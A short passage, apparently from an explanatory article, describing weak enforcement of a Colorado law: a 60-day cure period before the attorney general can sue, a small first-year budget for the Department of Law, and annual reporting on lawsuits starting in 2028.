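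Enforcement in Colorado also looks weak. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. For the law's first fiscal year, the legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department can reassign other staff, but that allocation alone isn't enough to check many rejection letters. Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many lawsuits the office has filed under the law and how many companies it has given time to fix a violation.
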